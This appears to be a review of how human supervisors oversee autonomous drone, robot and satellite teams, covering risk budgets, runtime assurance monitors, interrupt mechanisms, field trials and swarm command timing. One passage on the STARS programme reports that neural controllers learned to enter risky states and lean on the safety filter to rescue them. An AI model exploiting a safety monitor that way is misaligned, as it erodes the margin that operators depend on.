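| Situation | Lowest charge allowed for the relay | Automatic response at that level | Decision left to the supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The other three drones are still outside | 10% | The relay flies home | Whether to start with the spare as relay |
| They are in the canyon and the spare is ready | 6% | The spare takes over, then the relay flies home | None |
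| They are in the canyon and there is no spare | 8% | The three fly out while the relay holds the link | Whether to sacrifice the relay and continue the search |

The limits change with the situation because, as in the threshold rule, recalling the relay causes a greater loss once other drones depend on it.

### Putting a price on risk in advance

Planners can divide a risk among agents through risk allocation. *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk* (2014) explains how to split one bound on the probability of failure into smaller bounds, one for each safety constraint. The chance that at least one constraint fails cannot exceed the sum of the separate chances. A commander who accepts a 5 per cent chance of losing at least one drone could therefore allow the relay 3 per cent and the other four drones 0.5 per cent each. The 5 per cent limit holds even if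 one gust could bring down two drones.

The team budget of Parimi and Williams works in a similar way. If a plan looks too dangerous for one agent, the user can lower the budget, and the planner must look for a more cautious and balanced plan. This control is simple but imprecise, since it reduces the risk available to every agent.

A risk budget limits how much risk a robot may take but does not specify what the team must gain in return. *Cooperative Risk-Aware Exploration in Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Systems Using Algorithmic Altruism* (2026) adds that requirement for exploring robots, drawing on the biology of animals that help their relatives. A robot may take more risk as long as the team gains more than the robot loses. If entering a collapsed tunnel would add 10 points of information for the team and 4 points of expected damage to the robot, the robot enters. People have to decide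 how many points a robot is worth before it reaches the tunnel, and that is the difficult judgement.

### Runtime assurance

In May 2016, a student pilot flying an F-16 over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft lost more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. The instructor, watching from another aircraft, recognised the danger and radioed "two recover" three times, but the student could not respond and the instructor had no way to take control. At the third call, an automatic system levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

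*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives this rescue as an example of runtime assurance, in which a simple, verified controller takes over when a complex one nears a limit. The complex controller may be a pilot, a planner or a neural network. It proposes a command, and a monitor checks where that command would lead. If the command is safe, it goes through unchanged; otherwise, the software replaces or adjusts it. The safety guarantee depends on the monitor and the simple controller, so engineers do not have to verify safety again each time they update the complex controller.

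The monitor has to act before the machine breaks the limit. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish the constraint set, which contains every state that obeys the rule now, from the safe set, which contains only states from which the machine can keep obeying it. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, but it is outside the safe set. A drone flying straight at a rock wall at speed v, with maximum braking a, can stop within distance d only if

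v² / (2a) ≤ d.

If a drone can brake at 4 metres per second squared and is 18 metres from a wall, its highest safe speed is 12 metres per second. At 15 metres per second, it needs about 28 metres to stop. A supervisor would see 18 metres of clear space, but the drone could no longer brake in time to avoid the wall.

There are two common ways to intervene. A switching filter hands control to the backup until the danger has passed. An optimising filter searches for the safe command closest to the proposed one, so it might slow the drone to 12 metres per second and leave it on its route. In a team, the smaller change is less likely to disrupt another agent's plan.

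The backup also needs a safe state to aim for. A multirotor can hover or land, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can move to an orbit that stays clear of its neighbour. The guarantee holds only while the real machine behaves like its mathematical model. For complicated machines, the safe sets that engineers calculate in advance tend to be much smaller than the true ones, so the filter blocks some safe actions.

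### Bounded autonomy in the STARS programme

The US Air Force Research Laboratory applied these ideas to satellites in a three-year programme called STARS. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2025), in *The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program*, describe neural networks that steer satellites around another spacecraft to inspect it. Runtime assurance checks the networks' commands against 14 constraints. For example, a satellite must slow down as it approaches, keep sensitive sensors pointed away from the Sun and conserve fuel. It must also follow a path that would miss the other spacecraft even if its thrusters failed.

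The operator is on the loop and can use a prototype screen to set the value of each constraint, rank the constraints by priority and switch them on or off. The operator can also choose between networks trained for different aims, such as saving fuel or time. If the satellite still behaves unacceptably, the operator can override the network with scripted commands.

An operator who dislikes a manoeuvre can tighten the constraint that allowed it instead of taking over, which also prevents similar manoeuvres later. The filter can check scripted commands too, which would protect the satellite from an operator's mistake. But it would also block an operator who had a good reason to cross a limit, unless the operator changed the setting first.

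As a side effect of training with the filter, networks learned to fly into risky states and rely on the filter to intervene, unless their reward included a penalty for each intervention. Without that penalty, they learned too little from the interventions, unlike the warehouse robot, whose interruptions taught it to stay indoors even on dry days.

The STARS team tested the software on laboratory drones that imitated the motion of satellites. The networks and most versions of the filter ran in under two milliseconds on spacecraft processors. There is good evidence that software can enforce such limits, but the team left its study of operators for later, so STARS has not yet shown that people set them well. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends trials with human operators to work out where the boundaries should lie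 and how authority should pass between person and machine.

### Limits that protect the mission as well as the machine

An agent can obey every safety rule and still fail the mission. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) simulated a car that had to pass certain checkpoints, stay out of restricted areas and reach its goal within a fuel budget. They introduced faults into its high-level commands, such as an order to skip a checkpoint, and tested each type of monitor in 108 runs.

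| What the monitor checked | Missions completed | Detection rate for mission faults |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 0% |
| Future safety of the car | 48% | 0% |
| Mission rules, at present only | 44% | 41% |
| Future safety of the car and of the mission | 73% | 59% |

Checking the mission helped only when the monitor looked ahead, because a monitor that checked only the present often reacted too late to recover. Even the best monitor sometimes rejected sound commands and sometimes failed to prevent a failure. In runs without faults, versions of it that looked different distances ahead rejected between 1 and 11 per cent of sound commands. In all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, the software had already switched to its fallback, which slowed the car and kept it in its lane, but the run still failed.

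Their monitor accepts a command only if it is safe for the car and leaves the mission achievable. A similar monitor on the relay drone would reject a command to stay airborne below the usual reserve, however much the team needed the link. Adding a mission check is therefore not enough to let the drone sacrifice its own safety for the team. The planners also have to relax the drone's own limit for that situation, as the canyon table does.

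### Prepared responses to an interruption

Planners can also prepare for the supervisor's interruptions. Farinelli, Marchi and colleagues (2015), in *A Mechanism for Smoothly Handling Human Interrupts in Team Oriented Plans*, did this for robotic boats that take water measurements. One or a few operators manage five to 25 boats and may notice a danger that the boats cannot detect, such as an approaching crewed vessel.

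The researchers wrote the team plan as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each token stands for a boat and each place for a stage of the plan. When the operator interrupts one boat, its token moves to a prepared sub-plan, such as a battery change, then returns to the stage it left, while the other boats carry on. A different interrupt moves every token, for instance to send the whole team to a safe position. Raeissi (2018), in *Modeling Supervisory Control in Multi-Robot Applications*, added an interrupt for dangerous water that makes boats cross one at a time so the operator can watch each closely.

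In the comparison plan, which had no prepared interrupts, the operator had to abort the mission, deal with the incident and enter the remaining locations again.

| Incident | Reduction in mission time | Reduction in operator's clicks |
|---|---|---|
| One boat needs a new battery | 6–48% | 64–80% |
| The same, but the other boats keep working in both plans | Not significant | 79–86% |
| An alarm affects all boats | Not significant | 16–68% |
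| Several boats enter dangerous water | 5–16% in seven of eight set-ups | 39–45% |

The 48 per cent saving came from one set-up, with three boats, 30 locations and a slow battery change. Savings in the other seven set-ups for that incident ranged from 6 to 27 per cent. These savings depended on a weak comparison, in which the whole team sat idle while one boat recharged. When Raeissi let the other boats continue, the time saving disappeared.

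The reduction in clicks is more convincing because it appeared for every incident, but the operator was simulated and always chose the right interrupt. In sea trials, one operator supervised up to nine real boats and used an interrupt to move the whole group. This showed that the method works in the field, but not how much it helps.

If the supervisor recalled the relay drone, a prepared interrupt could have the spare take over the link before the relay left. This would protect the drones in the canyon even if the supervisor had forgotten about them.

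### Robots that stay out of the supervisor's keep-out zone

A robot that turns away from an obstacle at the last safe moment obeys its limits, but its supervisor may still override it unnecessarily. In *Modeling Supervisor Safe Sets for Improving Collaboration in Human-Robot Teams*, McPherson, Scobee and colleagues (2018) tried to prevent such overrides by setting the robots' limit where the supervisor would have set it.

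Their model treats the supervisor as a human form of runtime assurance. The supervisor uses a rough idea of how the robots move to form a mental keep-out zone around each obstacle, and intervenes when a robot enters it. A supervisor who thinks the robots turn slowly will form a large zone and intervene even when a robot could still turn in time.

To estimate a person's zone, the researchers first calculated candidate zones for robots with different maximum turning rates. Each candidate assigns a value V to every position and heading, which measures how much clearance the robot can still guarantee. If the person always means to intervene at the same level of V, the values at the p points where they actually intervened, x₁ to xₚ, should cluster around it. The best estimates of that level, μ, and of the person's inconsistency, σ², are

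μ = (1/p) Σ V(xᵢ) and σ² = (1/p) Σ (V(xᵢ) − μ)².

The software chooses the candidate under which the observed interventions are most probable, and the robots then turn away when V falls to μ.

If the supervisor were perfectly consistent and the estimate were perfect, this would eliminate unneeded overrides. A robot that has detected an obstacle never enters the zone, so any robot inside it must have missed the obstacle and needs help. Real supervisors vary, and about half of their past interventions occurred before V had fallen to μ. Turning away earlier, at μ + 2σ, would avoid more than 97 per cent of the points where they intervened but make the detours longer.

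McPherson and colleagues recruited 12 people and analysed the results of 11. Participants first drove a simulated robot for one minute. They then watched robots heading for obstacles and marked where they would step in, which provided the data for the software. Finally, they supervised teams of robots crossing a screen with ten obstacles. Each robot had a 20 per cent chance of failing to detect an obstacle, and participants could remove the obstacle to save the robot. Removing an obstacle lowered the score by half as much as a crash, so guessing was a poor strategy.

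Each participant supervised teams with three different zones. The standard zone came from the robots' true movement, the learned zone from that participant's interventions, and the conservative zone from doubling the effective size of every obstacle.

| Zone | Unneeded overrides per trial | Share of the standard figure | Share the model predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.54 | 100% | 100% |
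| Learned | 7.31 | 58% | 55% |
| Conservative | 4.68 | 37% | 29% |

The learned zone led to significantly fewer unneeded overrides than the standard one (p = 0.03, meaning a difference this large would be unlikely by chance). The conservative zone also reduced them significantly, and its results did not differ significantly from the learned zone's. The learned zone did not significantly improve measures of trust (p = 0.21), and participants showed no clear preference between the learned and conservative zones.

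The model predicted fairly well when people would intervene, but the experiment gives little reason to prefer learning each supervisor's zone to simply having robots keep further away. The best argument for learning is that the learned zone gave shorter detours than the conservative one for nine of the 11 participants. But McPherson and colleagues suspect that people cared more about understanding a robot's intentions than about short paths.

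A detour in this game took a little time, and no robot depended on another. In a real mission, the action that alarms the supervisor may be essential. Suppose the relay drone learns that its supervisor usually recalls it at 15 per cent charge, so it flies home at 16 per cent. If the other three are in the canyon, leaving early has the same expected loss as a recall, which was 105 in the earlier example, compared with 30 for staying. A count of overrides would miss this loss because the drone left before the supervisor recalled it.

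Past interventions also reflect what the supervisor could see at the time, which was mostly the danger to one drone, so a limit learned from them would repeat that bias. Robots can sensibly keep their distance when a detour matters little, but if the mission requires a narrow margin, planners would do better to show the supervisor the manoeuvre beforehand.

### Approval at chosen points

Some recent drone systems combine fixed limits with a preview. In *Agentic AI for Safety-critical Multi-drone Systems*, Merritt, Jarabo-Peñas and colleagues (2026) describe a prototype they built for emergency response and for monitoring sites such as power plants. The operator gives an order in ordinary language, and five programs based on language models break it into tasks. Conventional software computes positions, then carries out the movements once the operator has previewed and approved them. Merritt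 and colleagues draw on work with Danish and Spanish emergency services to argue for limits that experts can adjust quickly and clear points for intervening in high-stakes actions. The prototype has controlled real drones and ground vehicles, but Merritt and colleagues leave open how well such approvals work in daily use and call for tests of situation awareness, trust and workload.

Nobody can preview every movement of a large team. Current guidance on AI agents in general favours fewer checkpoints, placed according to how risky, sensitive and reversible an action is. Developers can relax these checkpoints as an agent proves reliable. In the canyon, the relay could take up its position without approval, but a human would have to decide whether to sacrifice it.

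### Cases that nobody foresaw

Critics object that planners cannot anticipate everything. Ten conditions that may each be present or absent produce 1,024 combinations, far more than a team can discuss before a search.

But a limit can work without specifying the cause of the danger. The F-16's rescue system only needed to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, not that the pilot was unconscious. A minimum clearance likewise protects a drone from a gust, a planning error or an unforeseen fault, as long as the drone measures the clearance correctly.

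Bad measurements are a more serious problem. MCAS on the 737 MAX also acted on a condition fixed in advance, and a false reading was enough to trigger it. If the relay drone overestimates its charge by five percentage points, a limit of 6 per cent will take effect when only 1 per cent is left. Planners can add a margin for such errors, which shortens flying time, or require a second, independent measurement.

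A limit can also work as intended and still lead to a bad decision. Suppose the relay reaches 6 per cent just as another drone finds the hiker, and rescuers need the video link for five more minutes. The planners never considered this case, so the relay hands over to the spare, which interrupts the video. STARS would let the operator change the limit during the mission, but that brings back the hurried judgement that the limits were supposed to replace.

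Planners can reduce this problem by deciding beforehand who may waive which limits. The supervisor might be allowed to waive the relay's battery limit, which would put a drone at risk, but not the minimum height above rescuers, which protects people. The software would record each waiver with the supervisor's reason, so the planners could revise the limit before the next search.

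## Whether supervisors' overrides improve missions

Allowing a supervisor to waive a limit makes sense only if the supervisor can add to what the planners and their software already know. The four views first disagree on this point. People who want a stop command always available can accept many mistaken overrides if a few others prevent serious harm. People who would protect coordinated manoeuvres expect most interruptions to make matters worse. Those who would rely on the agent, or on limits fixed in advance, expect a supervisor to help in a few cases, which they want the agent or the planners to identify.

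Jiang and colleagues found that well-timed help let a single robot explore more ground. A supervisor with several robots has to divide attention among them, so an override that helps one robot may still leave the team worse off.

### Twelve search missions with and without an operator

Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy*, tested this outdoors with real robots. They worked with CSIRO, the Australian science agency, whose team had tied for the top score in the final of the DARPA underground contest. The test course, in Brisbane, had tunnels, ramps, barriers and dead ends. Three robots, or four in one pair of missions, had 30 minutes to find 16 objects, such as ropes, helmets and a mannequin representing a survivor.

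Two operators each completed three pairs of missions. In the first mission of each pair, the operator could steer a robot by hand, give it a waypoint or mark an area for the team to explore first. In the second, the robots explored on their own, and the operator could only confirm the objects they had detected. Safety observers with emergency stops followed the robots in both missions.

The teams with an operator free to intervene found 90 of 96 objects, against 81 for the robots alone. They covered 17,714 square metres against 15,937, or about 11 per cent more. They also made their first find sooner, after 2 minutes 24 seconds on average instead of 3 minutes 2 seconds. The results of the individual missions are less one-sided than these totals:

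| Course | Operator | Objects found with the operator free to intervene | Objects found by the robots alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 15 | 15 |
| 1 | Second | 16 | 13 |
| 2 | First | 14 | 7 |
| 2 | Second | 14 | 14 |
| 3 | First | 15 | 14 |
| 3 | Second | 16 | 16 |

The last column adds up to 79. The published total of 81 seems to include two objects on course 2 that the operator confirmed after the 30 minutes were up.

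Most of the difference comes from the first operator's missions on course 2, where the researchers had added an obstacle that left only a narrow gap. One robot working alone got past the gap, but its software generated no new task on the other side, so it went no further. When interviewed afterwards, the operator thought a couple of waypoints would have been enough to keep it moving. Without this pair of missions, the operators' teams found 76 objects and the robots alone found 72. The obstacle did not always stop the robots, which found 14 objects alone in the other pair of missions on that course.

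The operator's team won three of the six pairs, and the other three were ties. If operators made no difference and chance decided each untied pair, the operator's team would win all three one time in eight. The trial therefore gives moderate evidence that operators help, and stronger evidence that they help when robots are stuck.

The study's design limits what can be concluded from the result. Both operators were experts with about 100 earlier missions each, and a novice might have done more harm. The operator-controlled mission always came first, so by the second mission the operator had already seen the course and its objects. This probably made it easier to confirm the robots' finds quickly. But any fault a robot developed during the session would have put the second mission, in which the robots worked alone, at a disadvantage.

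The order may also partly explain why operators responded more slowly to new detections when they were free to intervene. They took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at a detection and another 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds and 31 seconds when they could only confirm finds. But some of this delay must come from having more to do, and the operators rated the missions they controlled as significantly more demanding. In a real rescue, a survivor whom a robot had already found would have to wait for the supervisor to look at the picture.

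The trial recorded too few safety events to show much about whether an operator makes missions safer. Robinson and colleagues counted two events with an operator in control and three without, which is as even as a split of five can be, though they treat it as a reduction of about a third per minute of robot time. With an operator, one robot fell into a ditch and an observer stopped another as a precaution on a steep ramp. Without one, a robot caught on equipment, another fell, and a third pulled at temporary fencing. One operator admitted not concentrating much on safety because the observers were watching the robots, so the trial hardly tested whether a supervisor alone would have prevented these events.

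The gains in the trial also can't be attributed to particular overrides. When the operators were in control, they steered by hand for only about two minutes per mission on average. For 70 per cent of the mission time, the robots were carrying out tasks or exploring areas that the operator had prioritised. That figure combines instructions that replaced what a robot was about to do with those that only told the team in advance what mattered.

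### What the operators learned by watching

The interviews give more detail about individual decisions. One operator recalled an earlier run in a cave, outside the 12 missions, when the operators lost confidence in the robots' software and took manual control to protect the robots. In doing so, they made the robots roll over, which damaged them.

The operators also misjudged robots that were doing well. While watching one mission on course 2, an operator thought the robots' paths would leave them too little time to cover the area, but they covered it quickly. The same operator said that in the previous mission they had taken over from the software that guides robots through doors because it was wasting time. After watching the software work, the operator thought that taking over would probably have done more damage. If operators had been free to act on every such doubt, some of their overrides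 would have been unnecessary.

The operators' reasons for stepping in were not always about the robots. One operator attributed a stronger urge to intervene to either a harder course or a bad mood after equipment trouble. Another reported switching to manual control partly out of panic, because a robot had fallen and time was running out. Steering one robot also meant leaving the others, so an operator with one robot at a door and another at the foot of a hill would have had to choose which to steer.

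After watching the robots work alone, the operators said they would intervene less. One said to "just leave them be, unless there's a clear-cut reason why you should intervene". They recommended that new operators first watch a mission without touching the controls. This is sensible advice, but what people learn depends on the mission they watch. The operator who watched the robots find only seven objects concluded that narrow gaps seemed to require human input.

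The evidence for this change of attitude is also only what the operators said they would do. Robinson and colleagues did not run more missions to see whether the operators held back, or whether they still stepped in when a robot needed help.

Holding back also led to worse outcomes at times. One operator, who was not allowed to intervene, watched a legged robot walk into a grassy area and fall. The operator would have moved it away if given control, which might have prevented the fall.

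CSIRO's earlier records suggest that a good team needs little steering. In four one-hour runs in a natural cave, the operators drove robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total, mainly to send them to new areas. Robinson and colleagues credit this manual driving with two extra finds, but all four runs scored four objects.

### When the supervisor takes the greater risk

An override can send a robot towards danger, as the University of Colorado team's final run shows. According to Biggie and colleagues, two of the supervisor's five interventions, in a narrow cave corridor and in fog, led to eight of the team's 18 finds. Those two interventions took about 14 of the run's 60 minutes.

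The fog was a case of missing information. The supervisor could see enough on the video to keep going and expected a large unexplored area beyond. The supervisor had to steer for almost ten minutes, during which the team scored one object. Once through the fog, the robot went back to exploring by itself. The team scored another five objects between minutes 35 and 39.

*Towards Reducing Human Supervision in Fielded Multi-Agent Systems*, by Biggie and Heckman, explains that the robot's software had not chosen to enter the corridor because a robot is more likely to get stuck or fall in such a narrow place. The supervisor looked at the shape of the cave, judged the risk acceptable and drove the robot in. This reversed the usual roles, because the agent kept to its safety margin and the supervisor ordered the locally unsafe action for the sake of the mission.

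The decision can be reasonable even if the robot's estimate of the danger is correct. Suppose the robot would find four objects if it stayed on easier ground and six if it got through the corridor. If it got stuck, it would find none. With r as the chance of getting stuck, entering is better when

6 × (1 − r) > 4,

which means that r must be below one third. A planner that rejects any corridor with a risk above 10 per cent would turn down a good opportunity whenever r lay between 10 and 33 per cent. Biggie and Heckman make a similar complaint about common decision software, which they say has no adequate way of weighing a risk against what the mission needs at that moment.

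Only three minutes after the start, the supervisor drove the robot in, and it went on to explore more than any of the other three. If it had got stuck, the team would have lost most of an hour's work from its most productive robot. The robot got through, but that doesn't show how likely it was to get stuck, because even with a one-in-two risk it would get through half the time.

It is also unclear how many objects the team would have found without the two interventions, because it had only one final run. The supervisor also helped without overriding the robots, by spotting five objects on their video that the detection software had missed and correcting the positions of two more. But the supervisor overlooked three objects for which the robots had sent back information, which Biggie and colleagues attribute to workload. Steering the robots leaves less time for this kind of checking.

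A person's greater boldness is not always an advantage. On the third Brisbane course, one operator thought a legged robot sent into the playground would almost certainly have fallen badly, because its feet could slip between large rocks. The robots working alone did not send it there, which the operator attributed to luck. The operator knew the rocks from experience and admitted that in an unfamiliar place nothing on the screen would have given enough warning. A supervisor who overrides a cautious robot therefore needs a reason to think the danger is smaller than the robot's estimate, or that the gain is worth the risk.

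### One operator and four vehicles at MIT

The Brisbane and Colorado supervisors mostly redirected individual robots. In a series of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), participants could instead change the mission plan for a whole team. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles: a helicopter drone, a fixed-wing drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed drone. The vehicles had to search for moving targets, track them and destroy the hostile ones, and the participant had to approve every shot.

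The vehicles divided the work through an auction. For each task, a vehicle bid the amount that the task would add to the value of its own schedule. The vehicles exchanged bids, the highest bidder took the task, and they repeated this until no two claimed the same one. This took less than a second for four vehicles and ten tasks. The operator decided which tasks the team should carry out and could add areas to search, but could not tell a particular vehicle where to go. Before approving a new plan, the operator could compare it with the current one and try to add another task, which the software rejected if there was not enough time or fuel.

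Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010), in *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, studied the effects of prompting operators more or less often. The 31 participants each completed three ten-minute sessions. Every 30, 45 or 120 seconds, depending on the session, a green button and a sound signalled that a better plan was available. Participants could also open the planning screen whenever they liked.

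Only nine operators generally looked at new plans when the system prompted them. The other 22 ignored the prompts or followed them only some of the time, and their teams performed significantly worse. Operators who ignored the prompts and rapidly replanned on their own increased their workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity.

This is the clearest evidence in the series that overrides can hurt, but participants chose for themselves whether to follow the prompts. The nine who did had more video game experience than average and no military experience, and participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards uncrewed vehicles. Skill or motivation may therefore explain some of the difference in performance. The experiment does not show that the other 22 would have done as well if required to follow the prompts.

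The nine who followed the prompts still changed about 30 per cent of the plans. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control*, by Cummings, How and colleagues, tested whether these changes helped by comparing the nine with a stand-in who opened every new plan immediately, accepted it unchanged and never added a search area. This person completed 27 sessions.

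| Part of the mission | Result of the nine compared with accepting every plan |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more with prompts every 30 or 45 seconds; no significant difference at 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% more at every rate, and up to 50% more |
| Keeping track of targets | No measurable improvement |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference |

The software planned each vehicle's search only four waypoints ahead because longer plans took too much computing, but a person could look at the whole map, see a large area that no vehicle had visited and send the team there. Tracking several moving targets with a few vehicles depends on fast, precise calculation, which the software already did well. For hostile targets, the armed drone followed a fixed procedure and waited for permission to fire, so there was little for a person to improve.

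The 50 per cent figure compares the best third of the participants with one obedient stand-in, so an average operator would probably have gained less. The stand-in neither changed plans nor added search areas, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the two. The gain may have come mainly from new search areas, which set the planner's priorities but leave it to assign the vehicles.

Part of the supervisors' advantage in area searched arose because frequent replanning reduced the ground the stand-in's team covered. Cummings and colleagues suggest that the vehicles searched when they had no other task, which happened more often when tasks had to wait for the next plan. With new plans every 120 seconds, the software alone covered about as much ground as the nine supervisors, but the supervisors still found more targets. They seem to have been better at judging when an area was worth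 searching again.

### Letting operators choose how often to replan

Because so many people had ignored the prompts, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) gave operators a dial to set the interval between prompts, from one second to six minutes, or to switch them off. In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, they tested the dial with 29 people, who each completed three 15-minute sessions. Operators used it in 54 of the 87 sessions (62 per cent).

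| Starting interval | Operators who left it unchanged | Average interval over the session | Team performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 12 of 29 | 65 seconds | Fewest targets found and least time tracking them |
| 45 seconds | 13 of 29 | 70 seconds | Most hostile targets destroyed |
| 120 seconds | 8 of 29 | 102 seconds | More targets found and tracked than at 30 seconds |

The averages exclude sessions in which someone switched the prompts off. Operators moved away from very short and very long intervals but stayed fairly close to the interval they started with. A default that a designer picks without much thought can therefore shape how a supervisor works for the whole mission.

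The dial evened out workload across the three starting intervals but did not improve the team's overall performance. Operators who started at 30 seconds still found fewer targets, even though they could slow the prompts down.

It is unclear why performance was poor when the starting interval was 30 seconds. On average, operators opened the planning screen about equally often whatever the starting interval, so more replanning cannot by itself explain the poor results. The intervals that operators chose also did not correlate with performance. The early alerts may have distracted them from identifying targets and choosing areas to search. If so, asking a supervisor to consider an override can do harm even when the supervisor doesn't change the plan.

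*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* (Maere and Clare, 2010) reports that more replanning led the team to destroy more targets but to track targets less well. Whether the replans helped may therefore depend on whether a commander cares more about destroying hostile targets or knowing where every boat is.

### Which overrides helped and which did harm

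Overrides helped most when the supervisor had information or a view of the mission that the software lacked, and used it to give a limited command. The Colorado supervisor saw a way through the fog, and the MIT operators noticed parts of the map that a short-range search had left out. On the second Brisbane course, a waypoint or two could have rescued a robot whose software had stopped producing tasks. In each case the software could then resume the detailed work.

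Overrides did harm when people took control mainly because they distrusted the software, as in the cave where the robots rolled over, or when they kept changing a plan before the team could benefit from it. Some overrides achieved nothing, such as the Colorado supervisor's attempt to walk a robot down the stairs. Distrust can also cause many small losses that nobody notices. In the study by McPherson and colleagues, participants often stepped in for robots that would have avoided the obstacle anyway.

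Steering a robot by hand is harder to classify, because it was the only way through the fog but occupied the supervisor for ten minutes. It seems worthwhile when the robot cannot continue without help, the radio link is good and the other robots can manage alone. If the robot is merely slower than the supervisor would like, setting a waypoint or a priority area gives much of the benefit and leaves the supervisor free to watch the rest of the team.

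These results support giving supervisors the authority to redirect a team, but they provide much less evidence about stopping an agent that is taking a risk for its teammates. In Brisbane, safety observers beside the robots made the emergency stops. In the Colorado team's run, only two interventions were meant to keep robots out of trouble. Both turned robots back from the exit, and both were probably unnecessary. The MIT researchers assumed that nothing could destroy the vehicles, so their operators never had to consider losing one.

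The agents also depended on one another far less than the canyon drones do. If a CSIRO robot left a passage unexplored, any other robot could explore it. The MIT vehicles could swap tasks without asking the operator. An unneeded override in such a team wastes some time, whereas recalling the relay drone cuts off three others inside the canyon. People who want to protect coordinated manoeuvres from overrides can therefore accept that operators found more objects in Brisbane and more targets at MIT, and still object to a recall in the middle of a relay handover.

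## Whether a supervisor can pick the right moment

A command's effect depends on where the agents are, how fast they are moving and what they have agreed among themselves, so a supervisor has to choose when to send a command as well as which one to send. A recall that would cut off three drones during a relay handover may do no harm a minute earlier or later. The most precise work on this timing concerns robot swarms, which are large groups of simple robots that coordinate by responding to their nearest neighbours.

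### How waiting can get a group to its goal sooner

In an invented case, a group of robots starts at position 0 and heads for position 10. Its speed always equals its remaining distance, so it starts fast and slows down as it gets closer. After time t, its position is

x(t) = 10 × (1 − e^(−t)).

Just as the group sets off, the goal changes from 10 to 4. If the supervisor sends the new goal at once, the remaining distance drops from 10 to 4, and the group's speed drops with it. The group then needs ln(4/0.1) = 3.69 time units to come within 0.1 of the new goal. If the supervisor waits, the group keeps its higher speed and reaches position 4 after 0.51 units. If the supervisor sends the new goal at that moment, the group stops there because it has no distance left to cover.

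| Supervisor sends the new goal after | Position at that moment | Total time to come within 0.1 of the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.69 |
| 0.30 | 2.59 | 2.94 |
| 0.51 | 4.00 | 0.51 |
| 0.70 | 5.03 | 3.04 |
| 1.00 | 6.32 | 4.14 |

Waiting helps only if the supervisor acts before about 0.85 units. After that, the result is worse than if the supervisor had acted immediately. To meet a deadline of 1 unit, the supervisor would have to send the new goal between 0.48 and 0.54 units. Sending it immediately would miss the deadline.

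The gain also depends on how the group moves. At a constant speed, the group would reach position 4 at the same time whether the supervisor sent the new goal at the start or on arrival. If the new goal were at −4, behind the group, the journey would get longer the longer the supervisor waited.

Sycara (2016), in *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, gives a formal definition of neglect benevolence. It starts from a system, a measure of performance, a human command and a goal. A state is neglect benevolent if applying the command in that state lowers performance, and the system shows neglect benevolence if it has at least one such state. If performance means speed, let T(x, d) be the time needed to reach the goal when the command arrives d units after the group was in state x. State x is then neglect benevolent if

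T(x, d) < T(x, 0) for some d > 0.

In the example, T(0, 0.51) is 0.51 and T(0, 0) is 3.69, so position 0 qualifies when the new goal is 4.

*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proves that such states exist for a class of linear systems and gives an algorithm for calculating the best moment to issue a command. Sycara, a co-author, describes the class as all stable linear time-invariant systems. In these systems, the rate of change is a fixed linear function of the current state and the input, and the system settles if left alone. The group in the example is such a system. The proof shows that waiting helps in some states, but not that a supervisor is likely to encounter one.

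A badly timed command can split a swarm. In a simulation that Sycara describes, only four robots reached a new goal when the swarm received it immediately, but all of them did when the command came later. In another case, with robots changing formation in a room, the best time for the command was 20.6 seconds, and 10.0 seconds was too early. Nagavalli's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University adds that timing alone can steer a swarm, because changing only the times at which some robots update their shared estimate can alter the value the whole swarm agrees on.

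In *Moderating Operator Influence in Human-Swarm Systems*, Ashcraft, Goodrich and Crandall contrast neglect benevolence with neglect tolerance, which is how long a system can perform well enough without human input. A supervisor of independent robots usually has reason to hurry, because each robot's performance falls while it waits for attention. For instance, waiting longer would not have helped the Brisbane robot whose software had stopped producing tasks. A supervisor of robots that coordinate their movements may need to wait before intervening.

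### Forty robots and a ten-second delay

Walker, Nunnally and colleagues looked for the effect in an experiment with 21 people (*Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, 2012). Each person guided a simulated swarm of 40 robots around a 100 by 100 metre field to find 40 targets. A target counted only if at least six robots detected it at once, so a scattered swarm could pass over a target without scoring.

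Participants could stop the swarm, give it a heading or switch on a rule that kept neighbouring robots 1.5 to 3 metres apart. Each robot misread a new heading by a random amount. It then adjusted its heading every two seconds towards the average of its own and its neighbours' headings, until the connected robots moved in the same direction. Each new heading introduced new errors, so the robots had to align again.

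Each participant completed three missions in random order. One had no delay. In another, commands took 10 seconds to reach the robots and the picture took 10 seconds to return, so participants waited 20 seconds to see any response. The remaining mission had the same delay, but the screen also showed each robot's predicted position at the time a new command could reach it.

| Average per mission | No delay | 10-second delay each way | Same delay with prediction |
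|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |
| Commands sent | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectivity of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |

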